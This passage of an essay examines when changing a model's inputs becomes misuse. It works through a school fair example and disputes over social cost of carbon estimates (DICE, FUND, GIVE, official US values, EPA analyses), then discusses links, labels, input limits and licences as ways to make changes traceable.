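The questions should also cover what visitors can legitimately conclude. A page full of warnings might stop people from treating a scenario as a prediction by persuading them that the model is worthless. Asking visitors which of their five answers most affected their result would show whether they had still learned something from the model.

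## When changing the inputs becomes misuse

Changing an input becomes misuse when people who see the result can't find out what changed or why someone chose to show them that run instead of another. It isn't misuse merely because the model's authors dislike the result. An editable model lets people produce results that its authors would reject, and users need that freedom in order to disagree.

### Four ways to get $500

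Suppose the school fair committee is deciding whether to hire the $800 tent. A parent who opposes the hire could use the committee's model in four ways to argue that a wet day would bring in only $500.

| Act | What she does | What she tells the other parents |
|---|---|---|
| Openly stated disagreement | Raises the share who stay home from 50 to 75 percent | "I think three-quarters stay home. With that change, the model gives $500." |
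| Undisclosed change | Makes the same change | "The committee's model gives $500." |
| Search for a wanted answer | Tries combinations until one gives $500 | The inputs of that run, but not that she tried others |
| Changed structure under the original name | Adds a rule that rain also halves spending | "The committee's model gives $500." |

Only the openly stated disagreement is clearly legitimate. An undisclosed change may come from haste, but it still presents the parent's judgment as the committee's. Adding a spending rule may even improve the model, but the parent shouldn't attribute that rule to the committee.

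A search is the hardest of these to detect, because every input may be defensible and she may disclose them all. If she tries four evenly spaced values of each input across the committee's ranges, 24 of the 64 runs come out below $800. A parent who wants the tent can choose from the other 40. Either of them can truthfully list the inputs of one run while hiding how many runs favoured the other side.

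Searching for inputs that produce a particular result is legitimate when searchers report that they did so. In a threshold test, for example, they state the input value at which the answer changes: "The tent pays for itself unless more than 60 percent stay home."

### How one percentage changes the cost of carbon

People have fought for years over the inputs to estimates of the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2). American agencies have used it to estimate the benefits of rules that cut emissions. A higher value makes a strict rule easier to justify.

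Much of the damage lies far in the future, so economists convert it into today's money with a discount rate. If damage D occurs in t years and the rate is r, its present value is

D / (1 + r)ᵗ.

Damage of $1,000 in 100 years has a present value of about $138 at a discount rate of 2 percent, $52 at 3 percent and $1.15 at 7 percent. Someone who accepts every climate assumption in a model can therefore cut the present value of that damage by a factor of about 120 by changing only the discount rate, from 2 to 7 percent.

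Both rates have serious defenders. Defenders of 7 percent argue that money spent on cutting emissions could have gone into other investments. At that rate, $1.15 invested today would grow to about $1,000 in a century, so spending more than $1.15 now to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now looks wasteful. Reason's *The Social Cost of Carbon Calculation Debate* describes 7 percent as the average pre-tax return on private capital in the United States. *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model* (Frei, Dayaratna and Gae, 2025), a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, adds that the New York Stock Exchange has returned 7 percent a year after inflation over two centuries.

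Resources for the Future's *When Put to the Test, Higher Social Cost of Carbon Stands Firm* defends a discount rate of 2 percent, citing the consensus of the economic literature and the long-run yield on US government bonds, which is about 2 percent after inflation. The research organisation built the GIVE model with the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions.

The other big dispute is about whose damage to count. Supporters of a global value argue that damage abroad can affect Americans, and that American emissions cuts may encourage other countries to make their own. Supporters of a domestic value doubt that other countries will fully reciprocate. They also object that Americans could pay more for a rule than they gain from it. The economist Ted Gayer noted that one rule had domestic climate benefits of $2–7 billion and compliance costs of $7.3 billion.

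### Rerunning the government's models

In *Empirically Constrained Climate Sensitivity and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Dayaratna, McKitrick and Kreutzer (2017) reran DICE and FUND, two of the three models then used to calculate the official American values of the social cost of carbon. They obtained the code from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and reproduced the official figures to the nearest dollar. Then they changed the input for climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from doubling atmospheric CO2.

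The official range, which came from climate simulations, had a median of 3.0°C and a long upper tail. They replaced it with a range from a 2015 study based largely on observations, with a median of 1.64°C. The table shows how this change and a 7 percent discount rate affect the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Inputs | DICE | FUND |
|---|---|---|
| Official climate sensitivity, 3% discount rate | $37.79 | $19.33 |
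| Lower climate sensitivity, 3% discount rate | $19.66 | $3.33 |
| Official climate sensitivity, 7% discount rate | $5.87 | −$0.37 |
| Lower climate sensitivity, 7% discount rate | $3.57 | −$1.10 |

A negative value means the tonne does more good than harm. FUND, unlike DICE, can produce a negative value because it allows gains in farming and forestry to outweigh losses elsewhere. The lower climate sensitivity cuts the DICE value by 48 percent, but raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent cuts it by 84 percent. In FUND, with a 3 percent discount rate, the lower sensitivity raises the chance of a negative value for 2020 from about 12 to 43 percent.

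Dayaratna and colleagues argued that estimates from observations had been consistently lower than those from simulations, and that their chosen study accounted for the heat that oceans absorb. Resources for the Future, however, says GIVE uses the IPCC's range because it reflects many studies instead of one. A reader can classify the rerun as an openly stated disagreement without settling this scientific dispute, because the paper names the old and new ranges, the discount rates and the source of the code. It also explains that the third official model, PAGE, is missing because outsiders couldn't get its code.

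The official version of DICE was itself an altered one, because a federal working group had modified the economist William Nordhaus's model, partly by adding the range for climate sensitivity. *The Climate in Climate Economics* later recalibrated the climate part of a newer DICE and reported that different consistent calibrations can change the social cost of carbon by a factor of four. A statement such as "DICE gives $38" therefore means little without the version of DICE that produced the figure.

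Eight years after the DICE and FUND paper, Frei and colleagues reran GIVE. Its central value for 2020 was $185 a tonne at a 2 percent discount rate that varies with economic growth in the simulations. They got $119 at a 2.5 percent rate that varies in a similar way, and $28 and $14 at fixed rates of 5 and 7 percent. They concluded that users could easily manipulate the model and that governments should not base policy on it.

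Resources for the Future read the same numbers as support for a high value. Most of the changes left the value between $100 and $200, and only fixed rates of 5 percent or more took it below $50, roughly the level used under President Obama. Because Heritage had listed its changes, the two sides could agree on what the runs produced and argue about which inputs were reasonable.

### Official values from 2010 to 2026

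Successive US administrations have also changed the inputs. In the next table, the values up to 2023 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

| Administration | Value per tonne of CO2 | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $50 (emitted in 2030, 2007 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| Trump, 2019 | $1 and $8 (2016 dollars) | 7% and 3% | United States only |
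| Biden, 2021 | $89 (emitted in 2030, 2020 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| Biden, 2023 | $140 and $380 (emitted in 2030, 2020 dollars) | 2.5% and 1.5% | Worldwide |
| Trump, 2025–26 | None | None | None |

The rise from $50 to $89 reflects both inflation and the working group's 2013 update to its estimates. The first Trump administration disclosed its two main changes, the domestic scope and the 7 percent rate. Both followed 2003 White House guidance for agencies to focus on domestic effects and use rates of 3 and 7 percent.

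The Biden administration also disclosed its rates and its new models. But National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) complained that the EPA's report did not show how much each new input contributed to the increase. The value for 2050 had risen from $85 to $310 even though the EPA now expected much lower emissions.

In the published figures, the value for 2030 rose from $89 to $140 even at the same nominal rate of 2.5 percent, which suggests that the lower discount rates do not account for the whole increase. This comparison is rough because the EPA had also changed how it applies the rate over time. To answer the complaint properly, the agency would have had to change one input at a time from the old version to the new one, report each step, and perhaps repeat the exercise in a different order to show how the changes interact.

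In May 2025 the White House stopped setting a common value for emissions. Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* not to put a money value on emissions, even where the courts required them to count the tonnes. He argued that the uncertainties were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. The uncertainties he named included the discount rate, future economic growth and the extent of human-caused climate change. The following month, the EPA proposed to repeal limits on power plants' carbon emissions. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that the agency's analysis gave the climate damage no money value.

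Clark disclosed this change and his reasons for it. But leaving climate damage out of a total has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Resources for the Future makes this objection to Heritage, which also wanted the government to drop the social cost of carbon. It argues that doing so would replace an uncertain range with an overly precise zero. An agency that follows Clark's guidance can still be transparent if it states next to each total that climate damage is missing.

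### Cases near the line

Frei and colleagues accuse the Biden administration of choosing inputs to justify rules it already wanted. The report shows that officials could have done this, because the result changes a lot with the inputs, but it doesn't show that they did. Officials who honestly preferred a 2 percent rate would have published the same figure.

To help separate the two, one can also ask whether the person gave a reason for the input before seeing the result, and whether she reported runs that hurt her case. Heritage did report one such run, in which GIVE with a fixed 2 percent rate gave a mean of $697, almost four times the official method's $185. Someone looking only for low values would have been tempted to omit it. The evidence about the governments is mixed. The Obama-era working group left out the 7 percent rate that White House guidance called for, although the National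 Academies later found that guidance inadequate for very long periods. The Biden White House recommended a 2 percent rate in 2023, the year the EPA published its higher values. Following official guidance is weaker evidence of good faith when the same administration has just rewritten it.

Shortening a model's time horizon can mislead readers even when the change is fully disclosed. The older models project damage 300 years ahead, and Dayaratna told Congress that he had reduced this in his reruns because nobody can predict technology that far into the future. In GIVE, dropping the second half of the modelled years lowers the 2020 value from $185 to $109. A critic can defend this change, but "a shorter horizon" may sound like a technical detail. To label it honestly, the critic would have to state that it treats all later damage as zero.

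The EPA's analysis of its February 2026 repeal of greenhouse gas limits for vehicles shows that details disclosed in a document may be left out of an announcement. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes four runs: one with the agency's updated assumptions, one with lower fuel prices, one that counts only the first two and a half years of fuel costs, and one with both changes. Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, reports a net loss to society of $180 billion in the run with updated assumptions. Counting only the first two and a half years of fuel costs turns this into a gain of $790 billion, and also lowering fuel prices raises the gain to almost $920 billion.

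The agency disclosed both changes and explained them. It expected the president's policies to lower fuel prices, and it cited research suggesting that car buyers give little weight to later savings on fuel. Tsai objects that drivers pay for fuel in later years even if they didn't think about it when they bought the car. The study the agency mainly relied on had concluded that stricter standards made the public $83 billion better off. The objection is persuasive, but it shows that the agency's reasons were weak, not that the agency hid the change.

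Most people heard a different figure. An EPA (2026) fact sheet announced more than $1.3 trillion in relief for Americans. According to Mother Jones' *Trump claimed his big EPA climate rollback will save Americans money* (2026), that sum covers cheaper vehicles and lower spending on electric cars and chargers. The agency's analysis put the extra costs, mainly for fuel and maintenance, at about $1.5 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, criticized the claim for leaving out every benefit of the standards. Officials arrived at the $1.3 trillion figure by reporting only the savings, without any of the four acts.

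An undisclosed change can also hide who made a judgment. The draft analysis from the previous summer had 63 pages. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that the White House's regulatory office added 30 of them, an appendix on car buyers' preferences, in the last days of the review. Outsiders learned this from the review records, which a reader who disagreed with the appendix needed in order to know whose argument it was.

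### Should builders lock the inputs?

Each step in the argument for restricting editing is partly true. The argument is that altered runs have the credibility of the original model, that readers cannot tell the difference, that people make worse decisions as a result, and that builders could prevent this by locking the inputs.

A parent who attributes her own input to the committee borrows its authority, but many people alter a model to attack it. Frei and colleagues wanted to show that no figure from GIVE deserved trust, including its $14. They still borrowed the EPA's authority by calling GIVE "An EPA Model" in their subtitle, although other institutions had built it and the EPA used it as one of three models. This made the model's weaknesses look like the agency's own. Locking the inputs would have prevented the criticism as well as the borrowing.

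Readers often can't tell from a single number or a screenshot that a run has been altered, but specialists can if they have public code and a list of changes. Resources for the Future examined each of Heritage's changes and explained which ones affected the result. Its reply helps other readers only if they see it, and nobody seems to have measured how many did.

Harm is hard to trace to a particular run. President Trump's order telling the EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon came on 20 January 2025, four days before Heritage published its GIVE report, so the report can't have caused the order. Heritage researchers had been publishing such reruns since *Loaded DICE* (Dayaratna and Kreutzer 2013), and these may have made the order more likely. Changed inputs had a clearer effect during the first Trump administration, when low official values played a role in several decisions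 to repeal or weaken rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. People who opposed those rules would not call this a harm, and barring outsiders from editing the models would not have prevented it, because the government chose the values itself.

Restricting access to a model's code can stop some altered runs. Dayaratna and colleagues never reran PAGE because they couldn't get its code. But the same restriction kept outsiders from checking a third of the official average. Restricting access would not have prevented the $1.3 trillion claim, which required only a published result and a decision to ignore the costs. Results from closed models can be quoted just as selectively. Someone determined to alter a closed model can also rebuild it from published equations, and readers would find the rebuilt version harder to compare with the original.

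Openness helps by exposing the change, at least to people who look. A temporary restriction is easier to justify than a permanent one. ScenarioMIP, a project that supplies scenarios to climate researchers, barred early users of its 2026 data from sharing it with third parties and asked them not to submit papers until after 1 September, when documentation was due. Without these restrictions, outsiders could have quoted the scenarios before they were able to look up what lay behind them. Everyone else had to wait, but only until a set date.

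### Making a change traceable

Builders can leave editing open and still make undisclosed changes harder to hide. They can start by publishing a dated reference version, because nobody can identify a change without knowing what the original contained. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria hosts the 3,131 scenarios collected for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. IIASA (2022) asks users to cite the version number and publishes notes on each release. Version 1.1 appeared seven months after version 1.0, partly because the public files differed from those used for the report. Keeping old versions available takes storage and some maintenance, but without them users may mistake an author's correction for tampering.

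#### Links and labels

The Map of AI Futures stores a user's estimates in the link to their page, so anyone who opens the link can see and change them. One early user's link contains 21 numbers. The link doesn't show which numbers differ from the defaults, who chose them or why. People can also share a picture of the results, but it doesn't include the inputs. The Map's creator had planned a way to compare two people's estimates but ran out of time.

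Such links are feasible even for large models. Each of the 1,832 scores in the Polycrisis Core Model has seven possible values, so the whole table would fit in fewer than 900 characters. A link that recorded only the changes would usually be much shorter and easier to check. But a link works only as long as the site and the matching version of the model stay online. It also can't record new rules, so a user who changes the model's structure has to publish her code or equations.

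A page can label a result with the inputs that were changed, so that the label appears in any picture of the result that people share. The school fair page might print "Share who stay home: 75% (committee's version of 1 May: 50%)" under the $500. This is better than a warning such as "unofficial result", which would make every disagreement look suspect and the committee's guess look like a fact. Users can crop a label out, but journalists could refuse to attribute an unlabelled result to a model.

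Links and labels don't reveal whether a user searched for inputs that gave the result she wanted, because they record only the run she chose to share. A page that counted her runs would still miss any she made on a private copy. It is better to show how the shared result compares with those from other combinations of inputs, as in "24 of 64 combinations bring in less than $800". Someone still has to choose the range for each input, but readers can see that other inputs give the opposite answer.

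#### Limits on inputs

Limits on inputs can block impossible values, such as 120 percent of visitors staying home, but they become risky when people disagree about what is reasonable. A slider limited to the EPA's 2023 discount rates, 1.5 to 2.5 percent, would exclude both rates in the government's 2003 guidance. A slider limited to the official 90 percent range for climate sensitivity, which started at 1.72°C, would have excluded the median of 1.64°C that Dayaratna and colleagues used.

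IIASA checks submitted global scenarios against reasonable ranges for a baseline period, mainly for emissions and energy. Bounds are safer here because data exist for that period. A page could also accept an unusual value and explain in a note why the authors consider it unlikely. IIASA and its partners offer a more restrictive alternative in the SENSES platform, where users filter existing scenarios by their own assumptions. According to IIASA, users who doubt that carbon removal will work can select scenarios that use little of it. Every result then comes from a modelling team, but users cannot explore a future that no team has modelled.

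#### Names and licences

A naming rule would require anyone who changes a model's structure to give it a new name and state which version it came from. A name like "DICE, 2013 federal version, with lower climate sensitivity" is clumsy, and headline writers will shorten it, but a completely new name can hide where the model came from.

Licences can turn these customs into obligations. IIASA's *License* for one of its climate scenario databases requires anyone who shares the data to say whether they have modified them and to keep any record of earlier modifications. It also forbids users to imply that IIASA endorses their use of the data. These conditions come from a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0. Builders can get the same protections without writing their own terms by using the standard version, as Ariadne's *License* does for another set of scenarios.

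IIASA also barred users from redistributing a substantial portion of the database, though they may publish figures, tables and analyses derived from the data. For the IPCC scenarios, IIASA's *AR6 Scenarios Database* (2022) explains a similar rule by the need to correct errors and add detail. If copies circulated freely, people might keep using old data without knowing it had been corrected. But the restriction also means that outsiders can't freely publish a complete alternative version, and someone might need an archive of old copies to check an earlier result.

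IIASA openly altered the standard licence, naming the original and listing the changed clauses at the end. Users who break the terms lose their rights under the licence, but regain them automatically if they correct the problem within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period suits someone who forgot to mention a change, but the licence does little about a false claim that spreads in an afternoon, and someone at IIASA would first have to notice the breach and pursue it. The licence also doesn't restrict uses that the law already allows without permission, which will often include quoting a single number in a speech.
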